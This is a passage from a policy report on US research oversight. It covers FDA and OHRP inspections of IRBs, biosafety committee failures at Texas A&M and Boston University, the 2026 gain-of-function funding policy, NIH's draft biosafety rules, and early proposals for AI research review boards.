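The middle column of waits applies if one visit covers every board an organization runs, and the last column applies if it covers only one. Both are based on a constant number of boards and on inspectors visiting everyone once before returning to anyone. The FDA actually inspected some boards several times, so others waited longer than the average. The figures for OHRP mean that most institutions will never receive a routine visit from it.

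The FDA's average includes two pandemic years, when it did only 52 and 20 inspections, but the agency did not return to its old pace afterward. Under FDA guidance, boards should get a return visit within five years, or within one year after a serious finding. Officials said they did not track whether they met those deadlines. According to GAO, the FDA calculated in 2024 that visiting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, but it was doing only about 100. At that pace, the average board would wait about 15 years between inspections.

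The agencies also use unreliable numbers to help choose which boards to inspect. Both look at how many protocols a board says it reviews, and OHRP does not verify the answers. GAO found 96 organizations that had reported the same total for every board they ran, 301 boards in all. One had added up the protocols for its eight boards and entered the sum for each one, which made each board look about eight times as busy as it was.

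A better plan would concentrate inspections on the boards that review the most research. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years, with no fixed schedule for other boards. OHRP was unsure of its authority to make routine inspections of independent boards until the Common Rule changed in 2018. It completed its first such inspection in 2022 and found violations.

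### What they find

Only 68 of the FDA's inspections, or 4 percent, led to its most serious classification. The rate for independent boards was 7 percent, which gives some support to critics of paid review. However, the most common faults in the FDA's letters to boards were poor minutes and missing written procedures.

OHRP, by contrast, found that the board had violated the rules in 52 percent of its routine inspections. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The FDA's 4 percent leaves out lesser faults, which it asks boards to correct voluntarily, and OHRP chooses some institutions because of warning signs, such as suspiciously few reported incidents. But OHRP also reads many more studies than the FDA does. Its findings included consent forms that did not adequately explain the risks, and approvals by boards that lacked enough information about the risks to decide.

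Few boards suffered lasting consequences. The FDA restricted the work of eight boards over the 12 years, and OHRP restricted none. Two organizations chose to dissolve their boards after inspections.

OHRP has had trouble judging the substance of a board's decision. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 sites compared lower and higher oxygen levels in premature babies, both within accepted medical guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower-oxygen group developed a potentially blinding eye disease, but more of them died. In 2013 OHRP determined that the board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks. It then suspended its enforcement until it could explain to boards which risks count as "reasonably foreseeable." It issued draft guidance in 2014 and was still working on the final version in January 2023.

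### The New York State Psychiatric Institute

A later investigation shows what a thorough inspection can uncover and how much work it takes. In 2021 a participant in a trial of the drug L-DOPA for older adults with depression died by suicide. The protocol excluded anyone taking medication for depression, but the researchers had tapered this person off such medication in order to enroll them. Neither the approved protocol nor the consent form mentioned tapering. The National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the trial, raised concerns with OHRP, and the two agencies spent five days that winter at the institute that ran the trial.

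In its letter of June 23, 2023, OHRP criticized the board's judgment as well as the researchers' conduct. Board members had generally failed to ask how the researchers would find depressed people who were not already on antidepressants, or what they would do if someone got worse. In another study, the board told the investigator to describe the tapering of medication in both the protocol and the consent form. The investigator added it only to the protocol, and the board approved the incomplete consent form several times. An inspector who checked only attendance and voting records could have missed all of this.

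That month OHRP halted all HHS-funded research involving people at the institute, as The Transmitter's *FDA describes objectionable conditions at New York State Psychiatric Institute* reported. OHRP lifted the restriction in January 2025, after the institute arranged to move its studies to outside boards while it rebuilt its own. Under the new plan, monitors would check each study after the first and third volunteers enrolled, and again six months after the first, according to OHRP's letter on the HHS website.

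OHRP ended the investigation with a letter dated April 17, 2025, almost three and a half years after the visit. Lisa Buchanan, who directed OHRP's compliance division, estimated that the case took 60 to 70 percent of the division's time, according to a news story excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The division had three or four people when GAO examined it, so it could not have done many investigations like this one even before the 2025 cuts.

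### GAO's recommendations and the cuts at OHRP

GAO concluded in January 2023 that neither agency had assessed how well boards protect research subjects. The HHS inspector general had recommended in 1998 that the agencies work with boards on performance measures, and a presidential commission had made a similar recommendation in 2011.

GAO made four recommendations. In October 2026, its website still listed three as unfinished, with the latest updates from December 2025.

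| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| OHRP should make the protocol counts in its registry accurate | Partly addressed. A revised form was waiting for approval from OHRP's leadership. |
| OHRP should assess every year whether it inspects enough boards | Open. OHRP was developing a new way to select boards. |
| The FDA should make the same yearly assessment | Partly addressed. GAO expects to close this after seeing the FDA's written procedures. |
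| HHS should bring experts together to examine measures of effectiveness, and adopt them as appropriate | Closed as implemented |

HHS satisfied the last recommendation without adopting any new measure. GAO closed it because the agencies had held meetings and asked for advice, including from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of volunteer experts.

In its October reply, SACHRP (2023) recommended that, in the short term, more money go to inspections, peer review and training. It acknowledged that inspections and accreditation are "proxies for quality and effectiveness," and asked for research grants to find better measures. The advice was reasonable, but it left HHS relying on the methods that had prompted GAO's criticism.

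The government then cut back on those methods. HHS canceled SACHRP's March 2025 meeting and ended the committee soon afterward, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). OHRP had about 21 employees when GAO examined it. Its staff fell to about 10 in the spring of 2025, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, which put full staffing at about 40.

In July 2025, OHRP also lost its director, Molly Klote, who had held the job for six months. She had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for someone to study parts of the revised Common Rule, according to *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025). *New Animal Research Oversight Office Proposed in President’s FY2027 Budget* (Cobb, 2026) notes that the president's 2027 budget proposal would place OHRP under an assistant secretary for civil rights and appeals.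 When GAO reported, OHRP was part of the office of the assistant secretary for health.

OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* shows a drop in enforcement. The office had 10 open cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 and two in the last, while quarterly complaints about human-subjects research rose from 25 to 40. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it received 47 complaints and had three open cases, none of them routine. The number of open cases fell partly because OHRP finished old ones, such as the one at the psychiatric institute, but it seems to have opened few new ones. HHS told GAO that staff reductions had slowed its work on the registry and would affect its plans for choosing inspections.

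### What accreditation adds

The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) is the only active accreditor in this field in the United States. Universities, hospitals and independent boards can apply. An applicant first compares its policies with AAHRPP's standards, which draw partly on the Common Rule and the FDA's rules, and fixes what falls short. Peers from the field then visit the applicant, review its policies and interview people there to see whether they understand the policies.

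Initial accreditation costs about $13,000 to $91,000, depending on how many protocols the board oversees, and annual fees run from about $6,000 to $28,000. AAHRPP has accredited about 200 American organizations, according to GAO, or roughly 11 percent of the 1,800 that run boards.

Accreditation covers a larger share of drug research than that figure suggests. Independent boards review much of that research, and AAHRPP says it has accredited all the major ones. But if all the major boards have the same credential, it can't help a hospital choose among them.

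Some experts GAO interviewed considered accreditation the hallmark of quality in the field. Others pointed out that the accreditor concentrates on policies and paperwork. Its site visitors do not audit a board's meetings or decisions, or talk to people who have taken part in research. Two unaccredited boards said they could meet federal rules without paying for accreditation. Federal officials said there was no evidence that accreditation makes boards better.

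It would be hard to tell whether accreditation improves boards' decisions by simply comparing accredited boards with unaccredited ones. Institutions that volunteer for accreditation can afford the fees and probably care more than most about their review systems, so their boards might have done better anyway. A fairer test would choose at random which applicants go through accreditation first, then compare the two groups' decisions on the same protocols before the second group begins.

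SACHRP thought accreditation would arguably improve boards, but warned that making it compulsory would probably close many small ones, such as those at colleges without a medical school. OHRP already considers accreditation when it chooses institutions for routine inspection. If it visits accredited institutions less often, it is relying on a credential whose effect nobody has demonstrated. AAHRPP does not seem to regard accreditation as a substitute for federal oversight. In *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)* (April 2025), it joined AEREO, PRIM&R and CARE-Q in calling on the government to protect and restore OHRP.

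### Better ways to judge a board

Compliance is easier to measure than the quality of a board's decisions because an inspector can count the members at a meeting or look for a missing paragraph in a consent form. Deciding whether a study's risks were reasonable takes judgment, and good boards can disagree. SACHRP noted that FDA inspectors are unlikely to cite a board for misjudging those risks.

Counting injuries would not show which boards work. A careful board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than a careless one that reviews surveys. Researchers, sponsors and hospitals also protect volunteers, so it is hard to know how much credit or blame the board deserves. When federal agencies revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of harmful events, which OHRP officials thought could help compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters questioned whether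 the results would be valid.

Min-Fu Tsan, whose proposals SACHRP cited, would still have inspectors check compliance with the regulations, but would choose more revealing requirements. Inspectors would check whether a board sends each study to the right level of review, considers and documents every criterion for approval, waives consent only when appropriate, and conducts continuing review on time. Checking the criteria for approval is feasible, since Lidz and colleagues did something similar with recordings of meetings. But a board could learn to mention every criterion without thinking hard about any of them, a danger SACHRP compared to schools teaching to the test.

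Surveys would add the views of people who have dealt with the board. One existing questionnaire asks volunteers whether the consent form prepared them for what happened in the study. Only one of the 11 organizations in GAO's sample surveyed volunteers, and a board that reviews research at other institutions usually doesn't have the volunteers' contact details. Volunteers also may not know that a safer design was possible. Researchers could be surveyed too, but they may prefer a board that asks little of them.

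Peer audits would come closer to testing a board's judgment. Experienced members of other boards would watch meetings and read the protocols behind a sample of decisions. Because committees often disagree, an audit would need several reviewers and should count a decision as an error only if most of them agree that it was one.

Mock protocols, like the one GAO used in 2009, are the most direct test of whether a board works. Members who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so the protocol should look like an ordinary submission. The FDA could add such tests to its plan for inspecting independent boards every five years. About 19 organizations run those boards, so it would need to test only about four a year.

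One mock protocol would show little, since even a good board sometimes misses a flaw. With five protocols, each containing one serious flaw, a board that catches 90 percent of such flaws would catch at least four about 92 percent of the time, while a board that catches 10 percent would almost never do so. But a board that catches 70 percent would catch at least four about 53 percent of the time. Five protocols could therefore identify a very careless board, but it would take many more to tell a good board from a mediocre one.

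## How well have biosafety committees controlled dangerous research?

It is hard to say how well biosafety committees control dangerous research, because few people have studied their decisions. No one seems to have sent them a fake proposal, as GAO did with commercial IRBs in 2009, and until 2025 outsiders usually had to request a committee's minutes. The failures that have become public suggest a recurring weakness: a committee can control only the work it knows about, and a federal agency can step in only if someone at the institution realizes it should be told.

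### When a committee has to ask NIH

The NIH Guidelines sort experiments into tiers according to who must approve them. The main ones are these:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| NIH and the local committee both approve | Injecting mice with a virus that carries part of the tetanus toxin gene |
| The local committee approves before the start | Adding a gene to a bacterium that causes disease in people |
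| The scientist notifies the committee at the start | Creating a genetically modified mouse that needs only basic containment |
| Exempt | Copying a harmless jellyfish gene in *E. coli* K-12 |

A few experiments also need the NIH director's approval, such as those that make a microbe resistant to a drug doctors need to control it, if the microbe is not known to acquire that resistance naturally.

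The tetanus experiment comes from NIH (2025) guidance on committee minutes, which includes sample entries for committees to imitate. Under the guidelines, committees must send work with a toxin's genes to NIH if the toxin kills half the animals tested at a dose below 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. A committee can therefore look up the toxin instead of judging whether the experiment seems dangerous enough to send to a federal agency.

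A committee must also ask NIH before it lowers the containment the guidelines require, or when it can't tell what containment they require. In another sample entry, a scientist wants to use a dog virus, stripped of genes it needs to reproduce, to carry new genes into rodents. The members notice that the virus is missing from the guidelines' list of risk groups, so they ask the institution's biosafety officer to check with NIH whether Biosafety Level 2 is enough.

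Rules like these should be easier to apply consistently than an IRB's "minor increase over minimal risk" standard. But the lists don't cover every dangerous experiment. A scientist could make a virus more harmful without using a potent toxin, adding drug resistance or asking for weaker containment.

For decades a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, also debated new kinds of experiment in public, and it later reviewed individual gene therapy trials. In April 2019 NIH ended those reviews, saying they duplicated work by the FDA and others, and reassigned the panel to advise on emerging technologies. A local committee can still ask NIH's staff for a ruling, but it can no longer count on a standing panel of outside experts to discuss a difficult trial in public.

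### Committees that did not meet

In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked biosafety committees around the country for their meeting minutes. It reported that some committees did not meet and that others would not release their minutes, although the NIH Guidelines required institutions to provide them on request.

Neither finding proves that a dangerous experiment went ahead. A small college might have had nothing for its committee to review, and a university might have withheld minutes because it feared terrorists or protesters. But a committee that never met could not have properly approved any work that needed its approval.

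*An Evaluation of the Role and Effectiveness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), by Margaret Race and Edward Hammond, drew on the survey and questioned whether the committees were fit to oversee high-containment laboratories. Hammond directed the Sunshine Project, so the paper does not independently confirm the group's findings.

Committee minutes remained hard to collect. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, said committees did not have to send them to NIH, so anyone who wanted a national picture would have had to request them from hundreds of institutions every few months. It cited reports in USA Today and Undark that some institutions had stonewalled journalists and campaigners.

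Some people inside the system also have a low opinion of it. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, published anonymous comments from its members along with its advice to NIH. One member described "wildly different interpretations of laboratory safety" across states and types of institution. Another, who had moved from military research to a university ten years earlier, saw almost no consequences there for breaking the rules unless someone's health was in clear danger. This member also complained that the official who hands out grant money oversees compliance, and compared this to foxes guarding a hen house. The association did not adopt these comments as its position, and frustrated members may have been the most likely to write. But Jonathan Green made much the same complaint about IRBs.

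### Unreported exposures at Texas A&M

The Sunshine Project's document requests later helped expose a serious failure at Texas A&M University. In February 2006 a laboratory worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause recurring fevers, after helping clean a chamber used to expose animals to airborne *Brucella*. The bacterium was a select agent, one of the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture regulate. The university had to report the infection to CDC immediately but did not do so until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project had asked for records.

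In June 2007 it emerged that three other workers had antibodies suggesting exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, another select agent. The university had not reported those results either. It pointed out that none of the three had become ill. On June 30 CDC suspended all the university's research on select agents. CDC inspectors found further violations, including that people without the required federal approval had access to the pathogens. In 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

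These exposures don't prove that the university's biosafety committee had approved bad experiments, since accidents can happen in well-planned ones. The clearest failure was that CDC didn't learn of the exposures, so it couldn't investigate while the work continued. As at Johns Hopkins, a federal agency imposed the suspension, and only after harm had occurred. But CDC's power, unlike NIH's, did not depend on research grants, because the select agent rules apply to any laboratory that holds the listed pathogens, including a private company's.

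### The chimeric coronavirus at Boston University

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a chimeric coronavirus they had made by putting the Omicron variant's spike protein onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. In tests on mice engineered to be highly vulnerable to infection, the chimera killed 80 percent of the mice, the early strain killed all of them, and Omicron killed none.

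The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work, and the scientists did it in a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory. But the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute whose grants the paper acknowledged, said it had first learned of the experiment from media reports. Emily Erbelding, an official there, said the scientists should have told the institute about their plans, because it might have wanted a special federal review.

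The university replied that it had no duty to do so. It said NIH money had paid for tools and equipment the scientists used but had not directly funded the experiment. It also denied that the work was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, because the chimera was less deadly than the early strain.

That last point depends on which parent virus is used for comparison, since the chimera was also far deadlier to these mice than Omicron. These mice are a poor guide to how many people a virus would kill, so the 80 percent figure was less alarming than some headlines suggested. Still, a reviewer deciding whether to allow the experiment would not have known the result.

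The local committee seems to have followed the NIH Guidelines, which required the committee's approval for this kind of work but not NIH's. A separate federal policy covered enhanced pandemic pathogens, but only if the health department was funding the research. So a committee could follow its rules and still approve an experiment that a federal agency would have wanted to discuss first.

### What public minutes reveal

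NIH announced in March 2025 that institutions would have to post the minutes of committee meetings held from June onward (University of Maine, 2025). NIH also publishes committee rosters on its website. Institutions can redact trade secrets and details that would directly compromise security, but they can't redact the names of committee members or lead scientists, or the pathogens a project uses if that information is already widely available.

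NIH tells committees to record the main points of discussion and the reasons for their decisions. The minutes do not have to be a transcript or identify speakers. NIH's two sample entries show how much a reader might learn from minutes that follow this guidance.

In the tetanus experiment, the mice's cells can make the toxin only if they contain a particular enzyme. According to the entry, this should protect a worker who accidentally gets injected. The entry also records that the biosafety officer will ask NIH to approve the work, so a reader can confirm that the committee put the experiment in the right tier. But the reader can't tell whether anyone tested the virus, which comes from an outside vendor, to make sure it works as described.

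The entry on the dog virus shows that a committee noticed a gap in the rules and asked for help. A reader would need later minutes to find out what NIH answered and whether the committee added precautions of its own. Even those would probably not show whether the scientist had left something important out of the application.

Minutes are more useful for checking how a committee works. They should show whether enough members were present, whether an outside member came, which experts took part and how many people voted no. They also show when the meeting began and ended. If a committee approved 30 projects in two and a half hours, it spent an average of at most five minutes on each. Some members may have studied the applications carefully beforehand, but a journalist would have good reason to ask whether they did.

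A confident entry in a committee's minutes doesn't prove that its decision was good, as Coast IRB's minutes on GAO's fake gel showed. Public minutes also don't cover research that researchers never submitted to the committee.

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk biology

The government responded to cases like Boston University's with a policy that defines dangerous research by its possible consequences and sends the hardest cases to a national board. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved it on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, and released it on July 28. It replaced a 2024 policy on dangerous pathogen research.

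The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. To fall under the ban, research on a biological agent must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Research that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome can receive federal money, but only after the following review:

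1. The scientist decides whether the proposed work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might be, the scientist and an institutional review entity prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The entity is a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences.
3. An official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful, and the funding agency checks the scientist's attestation.
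4. If the agency is considering the project for funding, the scientist and the review entity write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
5. A single national board reviews these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
6. The funding agency decides.

The national board advises, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The policy describes the board as an "independent third-party review body" and its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up and it includes government officials. The agency can't lawfully fund work that it concludes meets the definition of dangerous research, but the policy does not expressly require it to accept the board's view of whether a project does.

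The local review entity is also less independent than it sounds. The policy bars members with conflicts of interest, but it only encourages institutions to include people from the community or the biosafety committee, whereas a biosafety committee must have at least two outside members. The entity writes the risk assessment with the scientist whose project it concerns. This is practical because the scientist knows the experiment best, but the national board may never see an assessment written without the applicant's help.

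Federal reviewers are not always strict either. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an NIH panel had doubts in 2016 about proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology but relied on assumptions and let them proceed without checking further. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research. If its reading of the emails is right, moving a decision to a national panel does not guarantee a more careful review.

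#### Penalties and gaps

The penalties are heavier than a biosafety committee could impose. If work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current funding for failing to recognize and report such work, and can become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

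Funding recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording invokes the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly lie to obtain federal money can owe up to three times the government's losses. This gives a university's lawyers a reason to take the attestations seriously.

The policy still has little control over private research. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its work in the field against the definitions. It must also report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main funding agency each year, even if a private donor pays for them, but the funding ban does not stop privately funded projects. An organization with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may count against it if it later seeks federal money. According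 to the policy, stopping all dangerous research would require a new law.

The policy also leaves out most purely computational work, such as building software that designs biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. It does apply if scientists want to make an agent designed this way in a laboratory.

Even some scientists who favor tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would add to the confusion over what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). For example, the policy's test is whether research enhances an agent's harmful consequences, but it does not specify which parent a chimera such as the Boston University virus should be compared with. The policy also contradicts itself by requiring a risk mitigation plan before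 potentially dangerous research can receive money, then stating that such a plan is "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" that research.

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported a more basic objection from other specialists in infectious disease and biosafety, who worried that the restrictions would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy does allow for some of this work. Under it, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its risks, and agency heads can ask the board for a decision within 30 days in an emergency or for national security.

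### NIH's draft for all biohazards

The July policy concerns a small share of biology, but in August NIH proposed to replace the rules that govern committees' everyday work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy covering biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins or prions. Under the current guidelines, a laboratory can study a dangerous natural virus without the committee's approval if the work doesn't use engineered genetic material. The draft would also cover such studies, but it would no longer cover genetically modified plants. As now, the rules would bind only institutions that receive NIH money.

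#### Assurances and incident reports

Institutions currently register their committees with NIH and update the membership every year. Under the draft, each institution would instead have to give NIH a written assurance that it will follow the policy, and could not conduct covered research until NIH approved the assurance. An assurance would last up to four years, and NIH could restrict or withdraw it. This would give NIH a tool much like the one OHRP used to halt research at Johns Hopkins. Its effect will depend partly on whether NIH checks the assurances, since OHRP once approved one for GAO's fake device company.

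The draft would also change what institutions must report to NIH. They would have 24 hours to report confirmed or possible laboratory infections, releases that could endanger the community, and any incident in the two highest levels of containment, even an equipment failure when the backup worked. They would also have to report work done without the committee's approval. A full report would follow within 30 days.

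Institutions could handle lesser incidents themselves, such as a mouse bite at a low containment level, but would have to post reports on them too. Under NIH's draft template, an institution would give the timeline, the cause, the training and protective equipment of the people involved, and its plan to prevent a repeat. It would have to avoid technical language as far as possible and name no one except the principal investigator. Reports would stay online for at least five years.

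If these rules had applied to Texas A&M in 2006, the public should have been able to read about the *Brucella* infection within months. But the university was already breaking a federal rule by not reporting the infection to CDC, and an institution willing to do that might leave an infection off its website too. An institution that honestly publishes every bite and spill could also look more dangerous than one that publishes nothing.

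To reduce the fear of reporting, the draft would create a national center to collect confidential accounts of near misses. NIH could not use these accounts to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

#### Lighter review for routine work

NIH doesn't currently let one member approve research on the whole committee's behalf. The draft would allow this for lower-risk work, such as studies of natural microbes in the second-lowest risk group or of well-characterized cell lines. The reviewer could send a project to the full committee, which would be told of every approval. As with expedited review at an IRB, a full meeting might never discuss a project that the reviewer wrongly considered routine. But members would have more time to review research on dangerous viruses.

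### What biosafety professionals wanted

ABSA International sent its advice in March 2026, five months before the draft appeared, and got much of what it asked for. It supported extending the rules to natural pathogens and toxins, keeping risk groups, and letting designated members review moderate-risk work. The last request also had support in NIH's focus groups. According to NIH's *NESBR Summary* (2026), participants warned that fully reviewing all work in the second-lowest risk group could burden committees, and scientists asked for a clear threshold for reporting incidents.

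The draft falls short of ABSA International's advice in some respects. The association wanted one system of risk assessment for all research, whoever pays for it, and clear standards for the authority and funding of biosafety oversight, comparable to those for IRBs. NIH's draft also compares biosafety oversight to IRBs, but compliance would still be a condition of NIH funding. The association also asked for realistic deadlines and for training before the rules take effect. NIH proposes to give institutions six months from publication of the final policy.

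The association also complained that NIH was too strict about how far from the institution outside members could live and about their apparent conflicts of interest, and said this made it hard to find willing people. It wanted institutions to oversee these appointments. That would make the seats easier to fill, but it would also give institutions more freedom to choose outsiders who are unlikely to object.

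People outside the association disagreed about how much to centralize oversight. At a meeting with the American Society for Microbiology, someone suggested giving institutional biosafety officers more power instead of requiring NIH's approval for certain experiments, according to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026). Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter control of pathogen research, wanted the new policy to apply to everyone and wanted Congress to write it into law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). Only a law or regulation that applies to everyone would reach a private laboratory that doesn't want federal money and holds no select agents.

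### Which decisions moved

The July policy gives the federal government more control over the most dangerous cases, while the August draft would transfer many ordinary decisions to local committees. Most of the changes described below come from NIH's comparison of its current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026).

| Decision | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| Whether to fund potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding agency, after a recommendation from the new national board |
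| Whether a project might be dangerous gain-of-function research | Stays first with the scientist and institution, with a check by the agency |
| First request to lower containment for microbes in the two highest risk groups | Stays with NIH, and the local committee must also approve |
| Later requests like one that NIH has already approved | From NIH to the local committee |
| Lower containment for microbes in the second-lowest risk group | From NIH to the local committee |
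| Natural microbes in the two highest risk groups | Local committee, which the current guidelines don't require |
| Many lower-risk projects | From the full committee to one member or a small group |

The draft might also move some decisions that NIH's comparison does not mention. The draft's list of work that needs NIH's approval omits two current triggers, potent toxins and drug resistance. Local committees would apparently decide on the toxins, unless the July policy also covered the work. That policy's seven outcomes include adding resistance to a useful drug, so the national board would probably see the most worrying proposals.

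The July policy set short deadlines. Counting from July 20, agencies had until October 18 to create the national board. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 120 days and 180 days. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) used the earlier one, November 17, and said the university's own procedures had to be in place by January 17, 2027.

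By early December there was no public sign that the board existed, that the agencies had issued their guidance, or that NIH had finalized its draft, on which comments closed on October 19. According to its *US biosafety policy and regulations*, Brookings had scheduled a public discussion of the policies and regulations for November 5.

The delay affects scientists whose projects are already on hold. NIH paused potentially dangerous work in 2025, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that this work will remain suspended until the guidance and the board are in place. Local committees still oversee other work. UCLA told its researchers to keep following their existing committee approvals and to watch for projects that might meet the new definitions.

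The arrangement depends on the second row of the table, because the national board reviews a project only if the scientist, the institution or the agency recognizes that it might be dangerous. The board may audit up to 25 percent of the attestations that a project is not dangerous, but it does not have to audit any. If it chooses them at random, a mistaken or dishonest attestation has at least a 75 percent chance of escaping the audit.

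## What kind of review board has been proposed for AI developers?

IRBs and biosafety committees review very little AI development. Since at least 2013, researchers have proposed other kinds of review for technology companies and AI laboratories. Under some of these proposals, the reviewers could only give advice.

### Why an IRB would miss most AI risk

An IRB considers only harm to a study's participants, not the long-range effects of the study's results. AI mostly endangers people who never joined a study, such as patients whose hospital buys a biased diagnostic tool or victims of a cyberattack planned using a model. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that many IRBs, including those at Stanford University, don't consider research about an algorithm part of their job, so they don't review most AI research.

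A developer might ask volunteers to attempt biology tasks with a new model's help, to test whether the model makes dangerous work easier. An IRB could check that the volunteers had consented and that their tasks were safe, but it would have no authority over the model's release, even if the volunteers' results were alarming.

Some reviewers consider wider effects, but often too late. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared IRBs with NeurIPS, a large AI conference that in 2020 began requiring authors to discuss their work's consequences for society. That year the conference sent 13 papers to ethics advisers after the researchers had finished the work, and rejected four of them.

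A review board for AI would have to consider broad effects early, when they are hardest to predict, and researchers might not give it much help. Prunkl and colleagues recount that a British funder once asked nanoscience applicants to list any health, environmental or social harms their work might cause. Most listed fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society.

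### Company committees for consumer research

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, Calo (2013) proposed, as a thought experiment, that every company doing large-scale consumer research set up a small committee of employees with varied training, such as law and engineering. The committee would follow fixed rules and a statement of principles like the Belmont Report. It would quickly approve projects clearly meant to help customers and look harder at others, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund. A year later, Facebook's emotional contagion experiment exposed the gap in oversight that the proposal addressed.

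Calo thought full IRB review would not suit companies, which have to move fast, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. The committee Calo proposed would mean fewer scandals for them and perhaps some protection from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. But it would have no outside members, and Calo did not say that management would have to accept its refusals. Calo also expected some companies to game the system.

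### A biosafety committee for AI

Earlier calls for AI review boards had not explained how to build one, so *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) went into much more detail. It used the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) as its main model. Like AI review boards, IBCs deal with very uncertain harms, and their risk groups might prevent some of the disagreement that vague standards cause among IRBs.

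Each institution would have a committee of at least seven people with expertise in AI, including at least one community member from outside the institution. The committee could therefore have fewer outsiders than an IBC. The institution would give the government an assurance, and a public registry would list its projects. Jordan answered the objection that a registry would expose trade secrets by saying that drug companies already register their trials.

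The committee would review projects before they begin and judge each one's risk of harm, but not its methods or the overall value of AI research. Applicants would describe the system, its network access and security, the people who would interact with it, any possible military use and their own ties to industry. Jordan also wanted one member to speak for the AI systems as they become more capable, much as veterinarians speak for laboratory animals.

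Jordan sorted AI systems into four risk groups by how bad the harm could be and whether anyone knows how to prevent or reverse it.

| Risk group | Possible harm to people or animals | Jordan's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A game that adjusts to the player |
| 2 | Limited, if nobody takes precautions in time | Diagnostic software that weakens doctors' own skills |
| 3 | Significant, so developers should build countermeasures alongside the system | AI that forms emotional bonds with people, as in the film "AI" |
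| 4 | Irreparable, with countermeasures still far off | A self-replicating superintelligence beyond human control |

Researchers would only have to notify the committee before starting a project in the lowest-risk group. They would need its approval for projects in the second group. The riskiest projects, and any deployment of a system without reliable ways to shut it down, would also go to a federal committee. Classroom demonstrations on isolated systems would be exempt.

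These groups would be hard to apply to today's general-purpose models. Nobody can look up the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, the way a biologist can look up a microbe's risk group. The same chatbot can also correct grammar, suggest a diagnosis and act as a companion, which puts it in at least two groups. If the committee always used the highest group that might apply, it would probably send every major model to the federal committee and decide little itself.

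It is also unclear how much power the federal committee would have. Jordan assigned some third-group projects to full federal review and others to federal review "for advice". The committee was to work like the NIH panel that had reviewed gene therapy trials, but that panel lost the role six months before Jordan's paper appeared.

Jordan said Congress would have to authorize the federal committee, and left open which agency should run the system. The paper warned that a board under a weak agency might be unable to enforce its decisions, and that powerful interests might capture the board or pack it with sympathetic members. It did not settle what would happen to a private company that refused to take part.

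### Ethics boards inside and outside the company

A company could also set up its own ethics board without waiting for Congress. The board might advise executives, review releases or choose some of the company's directors. Its power would depend largely on its legal form.

Board members who are employees can learn what is happening inside the company fairly easily, but management can fire them or close the board. An external board, such as a separate nonprofit or trust, is harder to get rid of but has to rely more on what the company tells it.

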